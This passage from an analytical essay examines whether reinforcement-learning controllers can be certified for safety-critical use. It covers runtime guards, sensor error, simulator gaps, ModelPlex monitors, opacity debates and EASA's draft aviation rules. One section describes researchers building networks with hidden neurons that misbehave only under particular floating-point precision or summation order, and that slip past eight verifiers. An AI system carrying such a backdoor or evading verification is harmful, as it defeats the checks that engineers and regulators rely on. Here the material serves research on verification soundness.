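The guard's rule uses the distance and speed that the sensors report, so a sensor error can make it allow an unsafe action. If a sensor reports the barrier as 3 metres further away than it is, then at 10 metres per second the guard allows acceleration at a reported 11.41 metres, when the true distance is 8.41 metres. Even with a dry track and a perfect brake, the cart then hits the barrier at about 5.5 metres per second.

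If engineers know how large the measurement error can be, they can include it in the proof. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, require a controller to choose commands that are safe for every true value within that error of the measured one. If the cart's distance sensor is accurate to within half a metre, the guard subtracts half a metre from each reading, which raises its limit at 10 metres per second only from 11.4 to 11.9 metres. But Mitsch and Platzer assume that the error never exceeds the known bound, and they leave it to sensor fusion, which combines the readings of several sensors, to detect faults and correct outliers.

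A learned vision system usually has no such bound. A network that finds the barrier in a camera image might be accurate to 10 centimetres in 999 images and miss the barrier in the next. No reasonable margin covers a barrier that the network hasn't detected. The guard's proof is still valid, but the claim that the cart won't crash is only as strong as the evidence about the camera network. If that evidence comes from testing, the engineers again need billions of test cases to support a claim that the failure rate is very low.

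Repeated images help less when their errors are correlated. Paterson and colleagues used the example of a requirement to detect a stop sign in 95% of frames. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing the sign ten times in a row would be about one in ten trillion. The real chance is probably higher because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, and whatever hides the sign in one frame, such as glare or a dirty lens, probably hides it in the next.

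One way to address this is to give the guard a simpler sensor than the policy has. The policy could steer by camera while the guard uses a laser rangefinder with a specified maximum error. This suits solid obstacles on a track, but it doesn't help when safety depends on what an object is, since a rangefinder can't detect whether a traffic light is red or whether a person at the kerb is about to cross. Even with a sensor that works correctly, a system can misinterpret the data if its model is too simple, as happened at Thule, where the radar detected a real echo and the system misinterpreted it.

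### From the simulator to the plant

Reinforcement learning usually takes place in a simulator, and researchers have tested many guarantees for learned policies only in simulation, including those from SMC-ES and PS2-RL. Smith warns that a simulation is built from a model, so it tests a program only against that model. Even a billion simulations of the cart with a braking rate of 5 would not show how it brakes in rain.

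Fulton and Platzer tested a guarded car in surroundings that departed from its model. In 5% of steps, the simulator shifted the car's position by two units, which the proved model did not allow for. Guarded policies crashed from between three and seven of the 12,848 starting states, depending on how long they had trained, compared with none before the shifts were added. Policies trained without the guard crashed from more than 10,500. In a further test, the number of starting states from which a guarded policy crashed rose from three to 18 when a quarter of the steps were disturbed, and to 41 when half were.

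So a guard can remain useful after its proof stops applying. But the test was fairly mild, because the shifts were occasional and random. A wet track weakens braking at every step, and a car that survives occasional shifts may not survive a constant one.

Training can also make a simulator's errors more dangerous. The learning algorithm favours whatever scores well in the simulator, and if the score rewards speed, the resulting policy tends to leave no safety margin. Suppose the brakes slow the vehicle at 5 metres per second squared in the simulator but only 4.5 in reality. If the policy has learned to brake from 10 metres per second exactly 10 metres before a barrier, the vehicle stops just in time in the simulator but hits the real barrier at about 3.2 metres per second. An engineer who wrote the rule by hand would probably have added a few metres for safety. Developers can reduce the problem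 by varying the braking rate during training, but they then have to choose a realistic range for it.

Engineers can check a model by measuring the real plant, but measurements alone don't go far enough. If they brake the real cart 3,000 times in the wet and it always slows at 2.5 metres per second squared or more, they can be 95% confident that no more than about one wet stop in 1,000 is worse. A cart that makes one such stop a minute could still have a worse one every 17 hours on average. The engineers can claim more than they measured if they understand, from the physics of the wheels and the track, why the rate can't fall much below the lowest they recorded. If that lowest rate was 3.5, the case that the cart will always achieve at least 2.5 is much stronger.

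### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Even with a perfect model of the plant, the network in the proof may differ from the network in the machine. Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The computer rounds after each operation, so their order can change the result. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the exact answer needs one binary digit too many. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1.

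Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to find cases where two verifiers had been wrong. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently on different computers. They hid a few extra neurons in an ordinary network that recognises handwritten digits. These neurons compute a sum like the one above, and the result determines whether the network works normally or gives wrong answers. One of the altered networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a graphics processor, worked when given ten images at a time but failed when given one, because the software added the numbers in a different order for a single image.

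Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on these networks, including β-CROWN, a forerunner of the tool that won the 2026 competition. All eight missed the network that reacts to precision and the hardest of the three that react to the order of addition. That last network never misbehaved in the eight computing environments they tried, but some orders of addition would make it misbehave. Several of these tools take rounding into account, but they use it to bound the exact mathematical result, and the result the machine computes can fall outside those bounds.

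These networks were sabotaged, and a normally trained one would rarely contain anything so sensitive. Rounding normally changes a network's output by a tiny amount. But if a policy picks the command with the highest score, and "brake" and "accelerate" score almost the same, a tiny change can switch its choice from one to the other. A proof that the scores differ by more than the rounding error would rule this out, but it requires a bound on that error for the hardware in use.

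In control, the manufacturer usually chooses the computer, so Hatfield-Dodds goes too far in calling conclusions that treat floating-point numbers as real numbers "completely irrelevant". Szász and colleagues note that a verifier can be sound for the deployed network if the machine always performs the operations in the same known order and the verifier uses that order with the same precision and rounding. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as multiples of a fixed small unit and makes rounding errors easier to bound. Bak and Tran round the inputs and run the network on every rounded input, which should also avoid the problem if the test computer and the aircraft's computer produce identical results.

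For a guard, the gap is narrower still. The cart's rule takes about a dozen arithmetic operations. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built a chain of proofs from a verified model of a physical system to the program that runs on its computer, and tried the result on commercially available robots. The proofs include the arithmetic. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, the developers proved that part with interval arithmetic, in which the computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each number, so rounding can only widen the range. VeriPhy does not prove that the physical surroundings behave like the model, and uses monitors to check this instead.

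### Monitors that check the model

Fulton and Platzer's model monitor, which tests whether the last movement matched the equations, comes from *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016), a method that automatically derives such monitors from a verified model and proves that each one checks the right conditions. In the paper's example, the water level in a tank must stay below a maximum. The controller measures the level at least once every ε seconds and may choose any inflow that can't fill the remaining space within that time. The monitor checks that the chosen inflow obeys this rule and that the level has since changed in line with that inflow. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex monitors with those in a Simplex system and notes that ModelPlex monitors check the whole model, including the physics, as well as the controller's choices.

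A system with a safety guarantee still needs a monitor because the guarantee is conditional. The proof establishes that the tank won't overflow if the water behaves as modelled, and the monitor checks whether it does. As long as every check succeeds, the proof applies to the run so far, and the model predicts no accident from the current state. But the monitor can't establish that the next step will fit the model.

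On the wet track, this limitation means the cart hits the barrier. After its last step of acceleration, the cart is 10.40 metres from the barrier at 10.2 metres per second, and the guard applies the brake. A tenth of a second later, its speed should be 9.7 metres per second but is 9.95. The monitor detects the difference immediately, but by then the cart is 9.4 metres from the barrier and needs 19.8 metres to stop. Switching to a backup controller cannot help, because the backup is to brake, and the brake is already on.

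Mitsch and Platzer explain that physical systems are harder to protect in this way than ordinary software because a program can often stop when a check fails, but a car can't undo what it has already done. A monitor can block a bad command before it reaches the motor, but it can only detect a physical deviation, such as a slipping wheel, from its effects. The 2016 paper therefore proves the fallback safe only if there is a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. Without that limit, the fallback is a best effort. For the cart, the limit would be the lowest possible braking rate, so the engineers still need the figure they would have used in the more cautious proof.

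Sensor errors delay detection further. Suppose the cart's speed sensor can be wrong by 0.2 metres per second in either direction. The change between two successive readings can then differ from the model's prediction by up to 0.4 even when nothing is wrong. The wet brake falls short by only 0.25 at each step, so a monitor that compares one reading with the next may accept every step until the cart reaches the barrier. Mitsch and Platzer found the same weakness in an example with two aircraft, where the measured speed of one could drift for several steps before the monitor raised an alarm. Their improved monitor uses information from all earlier readings. On the wet track, it would detect the accumulated shortfall after at most four braking steps, which is still too late for a cart at the guard's limit.

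Monitors are much more useful when trouble develops slowly or can be detected early. If the engineers prove the rule for a braking rate of 4, and wear gradually reduces the real rate from 5 to 4.5, a monitor can trigger a maintenance alert before the proof stops applying. The cart could also test its brake briefly while it still has room to stop on a wet track, and the guard could then set the limit to match the measured braking rate. This would recover most of the speed lost to the cautious model, though the cart would still be in danger if the last few metres of the track were wetter than where it tested the brake.

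### Conventional controllers have models too

A braking rule that an engineer derived by hand from the same equations would also depend on the figure of 5 metres per second squared and could fail in the rain for the same reason. Fetzer and Smith were writing about conventional software, and the station at Thule had no learned components. A regulator who rejected every safety argument that relies on a model would also have to reject those for existing aircraft. A mismatch between a model and the real system is therefore not, by itself, a reason to treat learned controllers differently.

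Some parts of the gap between the model and the real system are wider for learned controllers. A conventional control law may need only a few dozen operations in a fixed order, so engineers can bound its rounding errors more easily than those of a network with thousands of additions spread across a parallel processor. Learned controllers are also often paired with learned perception, which has no guaranteed limit on its errors. And developers tend to choose reinforcement learning when they lack a good explicit model, but a proof requires one. A guard avoids the arithmetic problem, but it still needs reliable sensors and a sound model of whatever it protects against.

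A guarded policy can also run into errors in the guard's model that a conventional controller would rarely encounter. Suppose a hand-written rule starts braking from 10 metres per second when the cart is 25 metres from the barrier. On the wet track the cart needs 20 metres to stop, so it stops safely even though the rule wasn't designed for rain. A policy that has learned to go as fast as the guard allows reaches the guard's limit on every run, so it crashes whenever the track is wet. Mitsch's proposal to reward a policy for keeping a larger safety margin would reduce this danger, because the cart would seldom be close enough to the limit for a wrong braking rate to cause a crash.

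## Whether opacity and unpredictability rule out certification

An engineer can read a conventional braking rule and see why it applies the brakes, but nobody can do this with a trained network. Some critics think this is reason enough to keep learned controllers out of dangerous machinery. Premise 2 of the argument for guarantees implies otherwise, because it bases confidence on what people have shown about a controller's behaviour, not on whether anyone understands how it works internally. But people call networks black boxes for several different reasons, and a proof addresses some of these complaints much better than others.

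### Four complaints about learned controllers

A critic may mean any of the following:

- Opacity: nobody can explain in human terms why the policy chooses its commands.
- Unpredictability: nobody can foresee a command without running the network.
- Brittleness: a tiny change in the input can change the command sharply.
- Untraceability: no part of the network corresponds to a requirement, as software standards expect.

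None of these complaints means that the network behaves randomly. If a frozen network always picks the command with the highest score, and its computer always does the arithmetic in the same way, the same reading always produces the same command. Suppose the cart's network has 5,000 weights and, at 10 metres per second, always brakes when the barrier is 20.00 metres away but accelerates when it is 19.99 metres away. This network is deterministic, yet all four complaints apply to it. No engineer can explain the switch or could have foreseen it without running the network, a difference of one centimetre reverses the command, and no requirement accounts for any of the weights.

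A controller can also be open to one of these complaints but not the others. The cart's guard is readable, but it switches from accelerating to braking when the distance falls from 11.42 to 11.40 metres. This abrupt change is harmless because it happens at the right distance. An engineer who tunes a rule by trial and error might end up with "brake if *d* is below 1.37*v* + 0.9", which is easy to read even though its numbers don't follow from any requirement.

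Opacity is the hardest of the four to define. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to anyone who doesn't know all its relevant steps. They take this to mean that the person can't access and check every step of the justification. By that standard nearly all software is opaque, since nobody can follow the millions of steps a processor takes each second. Another philosopher, Julian Newman, replied that well-designed software is not opaque because its modular structure lets people find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek disagree, partly because good software engineering also hides details on purpose.

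Newman's reply does help explain what a network lacks. A conventional braking program might have one module that calculates the stopping distance and another that compares it with *d*, and an engineer can check each separately. A trained network normally has no part identifiable as "stopping distance". Bloomfield and Rushby mention recent progress in linking groups of artificial neurons to concepts but consider it some way short of what assurance requires.

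### The case for near-complete understanding

Bloomfield and Rushby also make the strongest case that opacity matters. Testing alone cannot justify enough confidence, so they want most of it to come from near-complete understanding of how the system works, its hazards, how the design removes or limits them, and whether the implementation follows the design. Machine learning doesn't allow such understanding, because developers arrive at the behaviour experimentally, adjusting weights over a large but limited set of examples. A safety case should therefore give a learned component little or no assurance credit.

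Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. People who take the trustworthiness perspective instead try to justify trust in the learned component itself, through careful training, testing and analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby see a spectrum between the two and think both have merit when done well. The methods they recommend resemble those that engineers developed some years ago for using off-the-shelf software, or software "of uncertain pedigree", in critical systems.

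They don't want to ban learned controllers. Their model is the nuclear power station, where an operational system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in if the plant leaves a safe range, and a shutdown system is the last resort. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. The limitation system is still useful because it reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

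In a self-driving car of this kind, a learned controller would drive. A second system, which might also use machine learning, would watch for danger and intervene early, and a conventionally engineered backup would brake at the last second. The second system would receive modest credit, enough to support a claim that the backup seldom has to act. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest several backups for different conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in heavy traffic, and cameras with speed control on motorways.

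The dispute is therefore about which component the safety case relies on. The guarded cart should satisfy both sides, since its safety case does not rely on the policy to avoid the barrier. Bloomfield and Rushby would object to an unguarded cart whose safety case relied on a proof about the network. They call guaranteed safe AI speculative and suggest that proofs about networks are often closer to static analysis than to full verification. Static analysis checks a program for certain kinds of fault, such as dividing by zero, but a program can pass and still do the wrong thing. The comparison fits the single-decision properties that Katz and colleagues checked for aircraft collision avoidance. It fits less well for a closed-loop proof that the cart never touches the barrier, because that proof covers the whole safety requirement.

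### What a proof can replace

Defenders of guarantees reply that a proof covers every input in its scope, whether or not anyone understands the network. A closed-loop proof for the cart would affect the four complaints differently:

| Complaint | Effect of the proof |
|---|---|
| Opacity | None |
| Unpredictability | Single commands remain hard to foresee, but no sequence of them leads to a collision |
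| Brittleness | The command may still jump, but the proof covers both sides of the jump |
| Untraceability | The network as a whole meets a requirement, though no single weight traces to one |

Brittleness is most worrying in policies that use cameras, because small changes to an image can make a learned policy do almost anything an attacker wants. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, calculate how large a change a policy can safely tolerate. They divide the policy into one network that estimates the state from the image and another that chooses a command for that state. Their program then works as follows:

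1. It picks a maximum size for the change and bounds the states that the first network could report.
2. It finds every command that the second network might give for those states.
3. It simulates each of these commands and repeats the process from the resulting states.
4. If no branch reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps, it certifies that size and tries a larger one.

Suppose the barrier is 20 metres away, and small changes to the image could make the first network output any distance from 19.6 to 20.4 metres. If the second network brakes throughout that range, the program has one branch to follow. If it brakes in part of the range and accelerates in the rest, the program has two, and ten such steps could produce 1,024. The certificate covers only one starting state and a limited number of steps, but nobody has to understand either network to obtain it.

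Bloomfield and Rushby respond that methods for guaranteeing robustness have not scaled to the object detector of a self-driving car, and that accurate perception matters more than robustness. A network that reported a clear road for every image would be perfectly robust but would miss every obstacle.

Elsewhere, they accept much of premise 2. They say it does not matter how an AI system arrived at a plan, schedule or design, as long as the result passes an independent check by properly assured tools. A guard applies this kind of check to one command at a time. If every command that passes is safe, then a network proved to give only passing commands is equally safe under the same model. Anyone who trusts the guard's check therefore needs a reason other than opacity to reject the proof. Good reasons could be that the verifier contains an error, the model is wrong, or the specification leaves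 something out, though the last two can also affect a guard.

### Reliability without explanation

Durán and Formanek defend trust in opaque computation by adapting process reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. In their version, computational reliabilism, a scientist may believe the results of a reliable computer simulation without following its steps. *Beyond transparency* (2025) distinguishes this view from transparency by locating the justification outside the algorithm, in the methods, measurements and expertise that people use to make it reliable.

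They list four sources of reliability: verification and validation, agreement between differently built models, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They rank verification and validation above expert knowledge because these methods rely on mathematics, whereas an expert's judgment may be idiosyncratic. Verification compares a program with its mathematical model, and validation compares the model with the world. A proof about the cart's network is a kind of verification, so the model it uses must still be validated, as premise 4 requires.

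Durán and Formanek also insist that people have reasons to trust the methods that establish reliability, which here include network verifiers. Bak and Tran's proof about aircraft collision avoidance took 3.7 million cases, which no person could check, so the proof was about as opaque as the networks. One remedy is for the verifier to record the steps of its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. People would then need to understand only the simpler program.

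Medicine offers precedents for relying on treatments that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. They have also trusted convincing explanations that were wrong. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because a theory predicted that this would prevent cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved it.

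These precedents support premise 2 in principle, but they don't carry over easily to aircraft. Clinical trials can't measure failure rates anywhere near as low as one in a billion. Doctors also rely on trials because they know so little about the causes of many diseases, whereas engineers understand bridges and brakes well enough to predict how a design will behave. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats opacity in medical AI as a problem when it hinders particular goals, such as making sure that a model works beyond the cases used to develop it. This matters for controllers too, since an assessor wants to know what happens outside the conditions covered by tests or proofs.

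*Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether there is a black box problem. It argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it for some other purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. On this view, they should pursue that purpose directly, and interpreting the algorithm is only one way to do so. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, also list clarifying interpretability among the tasks philosophers still face. For a controller, the argument in *Against Interpretability* suggests asking what engineers would use an explanation for.

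### One serious error

Reliabilism has an obvious weakness for safety, because a process that is nearly always right can still fail disastrously. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, responds to a version of this objection from Humphreys, who argued that one serious enough error should end our trust in an algorithm even if it hardly changes the error rate.

Durán's example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance software reused modules from Ariane 4, where they had worked. One module converted a number representing horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory, and the number exceeded that limit. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself.

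Durán replies that such errors occur when one of the grounds for calling the algorithm reliable was inadequate, incorrect or missing. The remedy is to tie the claim of reliability to particular conditions and withdraw it when they change. He makes an exception for a random fault, which need not count against an algorithm if it doesn't recur when the algorithm runs again. This exception helps little with a frozen network, because a deterministic network repeats a mistake whenever it gets the same input.

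It is sensible to tie reliability to conditions, and a guarantee does this by stating its model. But people still have to notice when the conditions change. The Ariane software was conventional code that engineers could read, yet they reused it without adequately checking it against the new trajectory. Durán says that formal verification would have detected the problem, but it would have had to use Ariane 5's range of velocities. A proof for Ariane 4's range could have been correct and still not have applied to Ariane 5.

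### The double standard for human operators

Defenders of opaque systems often accuse their critics of a double standard. Regulators license human pilots and drivers based on training, tests and experience, although nobody can trace a pilot's decision through the neurons that produced it. People can give reasons for their actions, but these may be rationalisations. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves describe the conscious mind as mostly reporting and interpreting decisions that begin in the subconscious.

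The charge is fair against anyone who demands a complete explanation of every component, but pilots and networks differ in relevant ways. People understand the world in similar ways, so they can often work out what another person believed. On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of British Midland flight 92, and smoke filled the cabin. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the pilots knew earlier versions of the Boeing 737 in which the cabin's ventilation units were on the right engine. They took the smoke as a sign that the right engine had failed, so they shut it down. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died. Investigators could reconstruct the pilots' mistaken reasoning, and training can correct a specific false belief.

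Pilots also differ from one another, so one pilot's misconception doesn't affect every flight, whereas a flaw in a frozen policy is present in every aircraft that carries it. But engineers can copy a network, replay its inputs exactly, run it a million times and in some cases prove things about it, none of which they can do with a pilot.

Holding networks to the same standard as people would not necessarily justify much confidence in the networks. Safety engineers plan for human error. The painkiller pump, for example, has to be safe whatever the patient does. Treating a learned policy the same way means adding a guard, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

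### A proved policy with a stuck sensor

Suppose engineers have proved that the network keeps the cart from hitting the barrier if the cart starts 50 metres away at 5 metres per second. The proof assumes that the distance sensor is always accurate to within half a metre. If the sensor sticks at 30 metres as the cart passes that point, the proof no longer applies, and the network has to respond to readings that could never occur together under the model. With an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the cart can't be going faster than about 10.2 metres per second when it is 30 metres away, but the network could now receive a reading of 30 metres and 14 metres per second. It may never have been trained on such a reading, and it might brake or accelerate in response.

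A readable controller would not necessarily do better. If the cart used the guard's rule with a braking rate of 5, a reading of 30 metres would allow it to accelerate up to about 16.6 metres per second. It would therefore never brake, and would hit the barrier at 15 metres per second. The rule's advantage is that an engineer can work this out with pencil and paper, see that safety depends on *d* being up to date, and might then add a check that the reading falls by about a metre per step at 10 metres per second.

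Engineers can also discover the danger without examining the network's internals, as long as they think to test for it. In a HAZOP review, they ask what would happen if a signal were late, wrong or absent. They could ask this about the distance reading, hold it at 30 metres in a simulator and see what the network does. The network is deterministic, so it would do the same on the real cart if the rest of the simulation is accurate.

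### A readable controller with no proof

Suppose the cart has no network and follows written rules instead. One rule is to brake if *d* is below the safe limit, and another is to accelerate if a second cart is approaching quickly from behind. Each rule is reasonable, but they give opposite commands when both conditions hold. If the program lets the second rule override the first, the cart may accelerate into the barrier.

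A reviewer would probably notice a conflict between two rules, but 30 yes-or-no conditions have over a billion combinations, too many for anyone to consider individually. Bloomfield and Rushby report that expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s that drew conclusions from written rules, declined partly because rules that were reasonable individually could be inconsistent or incomplete together. A solver of the kind that checks networks can also search these combinations, and if it finds a bad one, an engineer can easily see which rules to change.

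Within the model, a proof gives much better evidence than readability. It would have exposed the conflicting rules if the model included the second cart. Readability helps more with the stuck sensor, which was outside the model. Premise 2 is therefore too strong. It holds for conditions that the proof covers, but confidence about other conditions depends partly on understanding the controller, or on having other layers of protection that work even if the controller misbehaves.

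### What engineers do with understanding

Understanding helps engineers find hazards that the specification or model left out. Much of this work concerns the system around the controller, as with the stuck sensor, but some hazards come from what a network has learned to rely on. Durán cites a classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but used the snow in the background instead of the animals' features. A policy that uses a camera could similarly learn to brake at a shadow that always fell in front of the barrier in the simulator. Tests in the same simulator would not reveal this, but an engineer who knew what the network relied on would see the problem.

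Understanding a policy also helps investigators after an accident. They can replay the inputs to a frozen network and change them one at a time until the bad command disappears. This may show which circumstances caused the error, but not which weights to correct. A policy built from parts is easier to investigate. Wu and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid policies that turn images directly into commands. If one network estimates the distance and another chooses the command, investigators can at least find out which was wrong.

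In 2018, an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking with a bicycle in Arizona. The car's records showed that in the 5.6 seconds before the collision, its sensor systems classified her as a vehicle, as "other", as a bicycle and as unknown. The classification kept changing, so the software never established where she was heading. Investigators could find this without explaining any network's weights, because the labels passed between the parts of the system were readable.

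Diagnosing faults makes later accidents less likely. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. The benefit would probably be smaller for a network that engineers can correct only by retraining, because each retraining may introduce new faults.

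Finally, understanding lets engineers predict the effects of a change. If the cart gets a weaker brake, they can put the new braking rate into the guard's rule and calculate the new limit. A trained network has no single number for the braking rate, so engineers have to retrain it and repeat the proof. For a small network this may take only minutes or hours, so it is more an inconvenience than a danger.

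Engineers can do a lot of this if they understand the system and its safety case well. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a way to test whether decision-makers have that understanding. They focus mainly on advanced general-purpose AI but consider the problem relevant to any safety-critical system. A decision-maker would have to show that they can reason about, explain, predict, challenge and revise their account of the system in its setting, the safety argument and the decision itself. The decision-maker would also record what they don't understand and whether it matters. For the guarded cart, an assessor could list the network's weights as not understood and argue that the collision claim doesn't depend on them. The method is provisional, and nobody has yet tried its tests on actual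 decision-makers.

### Interpretable and distilled policies

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, would avoid opacity by using models that people can read from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues against the common practice of building an opaque model and then explaining it. The Next Web (2020), reporting on her argument, calls it a myth that readable models have to be less accurate, and notes that whether they are less accurate depends on the problem and the available data.

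Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* defends the practice that Rudin criticises. He accepts that explanations of opaque models are often incomplete and sometimes unrealistic, but he thinks the field is broadly right to put interpretability first. Such explanations may be enough for someone who wants to know why a bank refused them a loan. A safety assessor needs more, because the cases that a simplified explanation leaves out may be the ones that cause accidents.

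The same problem affects distillation, in which developers run an opaque network in many states, record its commands and fit a short set of readable rules to them. If the rules agree with the cart's network on 99.9% of the decisions it makes in service, and it makes ten decisions a second, the two disagree every 100 seconds on average, probably most often near the distance where braking has to begin. A proof about the rules does not cover the network if the network stays in control.

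Developers can instead discard the network and install the rules. For speeds up to 10 metres per second, the cart could use a ten-row table that gives the distance below which it must brake for each band of 1 metre per second. To prove the table safe, an engineer only has to check that each distance is at least the guard's limit for the highest speed in that band. The top row needs at least 11.41 metres. At 9 metres per second, the guard's rule would allow acceleration down to 9.37 metres, so the simpler controller makes the cart brake about 2 metres earlier. The network is then only a design tool, and an assessor can treat the table like any other software.

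This works because the cart has only two state variables. With a dozen, the table would be unmanageably large. A set of rules that divides the states only where the command changes would be smaller, but it could still be far too long for anyone to understand. Distillation is therefore most useful for small systems that engineers can already verify directly. For a larger policy, a readable guard is easier to write than a readable copy.

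## What regulators and standards accept

As of December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA has a finished rule for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. A manufacturer can still apply for approval, but it must agree project-specific terms with the regulator. Outside aviation, the main industrial standard already allows an untrusted controller if a separate safety system keeps the plant out of danger.

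### Europe's draft rules for aviation

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the rules cover supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in unlabelled examples. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning later. Public comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

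The proposal rules out learning in service. EASA told the trade publication Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that learning has to happen offline and that manufacturers must introduce updates through a controlled, documented process. EASA also intends to limit how critical an AI system's function may be, at least at first. Operators would have to monitor each system in service for signs of worsening performance.

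EASA's guidance first covered reinforcement learning in Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, dated 3 June (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. The paper sets out what EASA expects to ask of manufacturers, but it isn't law. The new issue also covers Level 3, or advanced automation, where the person responsible may be elsewhere or absent. These levels measure autonomy and are separate from software levels A to E. A cart that brakes and accelerates by itself would be at Level 2 if an attendant could override it and at Level 3 if it had no attendant. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035, or any Level 3 system that nobody can override before 2050.

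*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post, summarises the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03. According to the post, EASA accepts that a learning system has too many possible inputs for anyone to verify it exhaustively, and aims instead for "bounded and managed uncertainty". The manufacturer declares the conditions the system is built for, and this declaration partly replaces tracing each output to a requirement.

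EASA's view is too pessimistic about small controllers. Bak and Tran checked every possible rounded input to the aircraft collision-avoidance networks over a limited range of speeds, and a closed-loop proof for the cart would cover every state in its model. The view is much more reasonable for a network that processes camera images, and most of the applications EASA has received so far are probably closer to that kind of network than to the cart.

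Two other ideas in the draft could affect learned controllers. The first is a "net safety benefit", which would let EASA lower the required assurance level by one step if a manufacturer shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This partly answers Bragg and Habli's worry that very tight constraints on a learning system could leave people less safe. The second is "shadow operations", in which a system receives real data but doesn't control anything. This works better for a system that labels images than for a controller. If the cart's network only watches while a conventional controller drives, its late braking never puts the cart in a worse state, so nobody sees how its errors would build up.

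EASA can make its guidance binding on an applicant before the rules are finished. In April 2022, after manufacturers proposed putting neural networks in aircraft, it issued a special condition for smaller aeroplanes, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). The condition requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper, though those objectives are optional for everyone else. EASA could presumably do the same with the objectives for reinforcement learning once Issue 03 is final.

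### Learning assurance compared with proof

EASA's guidance centers on learning assurance. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer quote EASA's definition in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. In short, learning assurance is planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with inputs it wasn't trained on, and tolerate small disturbances.

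Suppose the cart's network had learned from 100,000 readings of distance and speed, each labelled "brake" or "accelerate". Learning assurance would then involve roughly these steps:

1. The engineers state the conditions the network is for, such as speeds up to 10 metres per second on a dry or wet track.
2. They show that the readings cover those conditions and that the labels are correct.
3. They train the network and keep records, so that an auditor can trace each version back to its data.
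4. They test it on separate readings and calculate a limit on its error rate in service.
5. They check that small changes to a reading don't change the command in a harmful way.
6. They show that the version on the cart's computer behaves like the one they trained.

The fourth step can use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result. If the network gives the wrong command on 1% of 10,000 test readings, engineers can add a margin of √(ln 20/20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. They can then be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 2.2% on readings drawn in the same way. At ten commands a second, that rate would mean a wrong command every 4.5 seconds on average. Most of these might be harmless, such as braking when the barrier is 40 metres away, but engineers can't tell from the error rate whether any of them leads to a collision.

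A closed-loop proof does settle that question, under its model. It needs no labelled readings and doesn't depend on how engineers trained the network. But learning assurance works where engineers have no model precise enough for a proof, such as when a camera has to recognise a runway. It also requires them to decide which conditions the system will face and to check that the onboard version matches the one they tested, work that a proof assumes has been done.

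So a proof could serve as evidence within learning assurance, most obviously in the fifth step, where it would cover all the small changes that a test only samples. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that people are exploring formal methods for neural networks and run-time monitors as acceptable ways to meet EASA's objectives. EASA worked on a project about formal methods with the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, and the project's report came out in April 2023. The partners matched formal methods to EASA's objectives and tried them on a network that estimates a component's remaining life. They checked properties such as robustness and monotonicity, which here might mean that more wear never lengthens the predicted life. These properties concern single outputs, like the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked on the collision-avoidance networks, so the project provides little evidence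 about closed loops.

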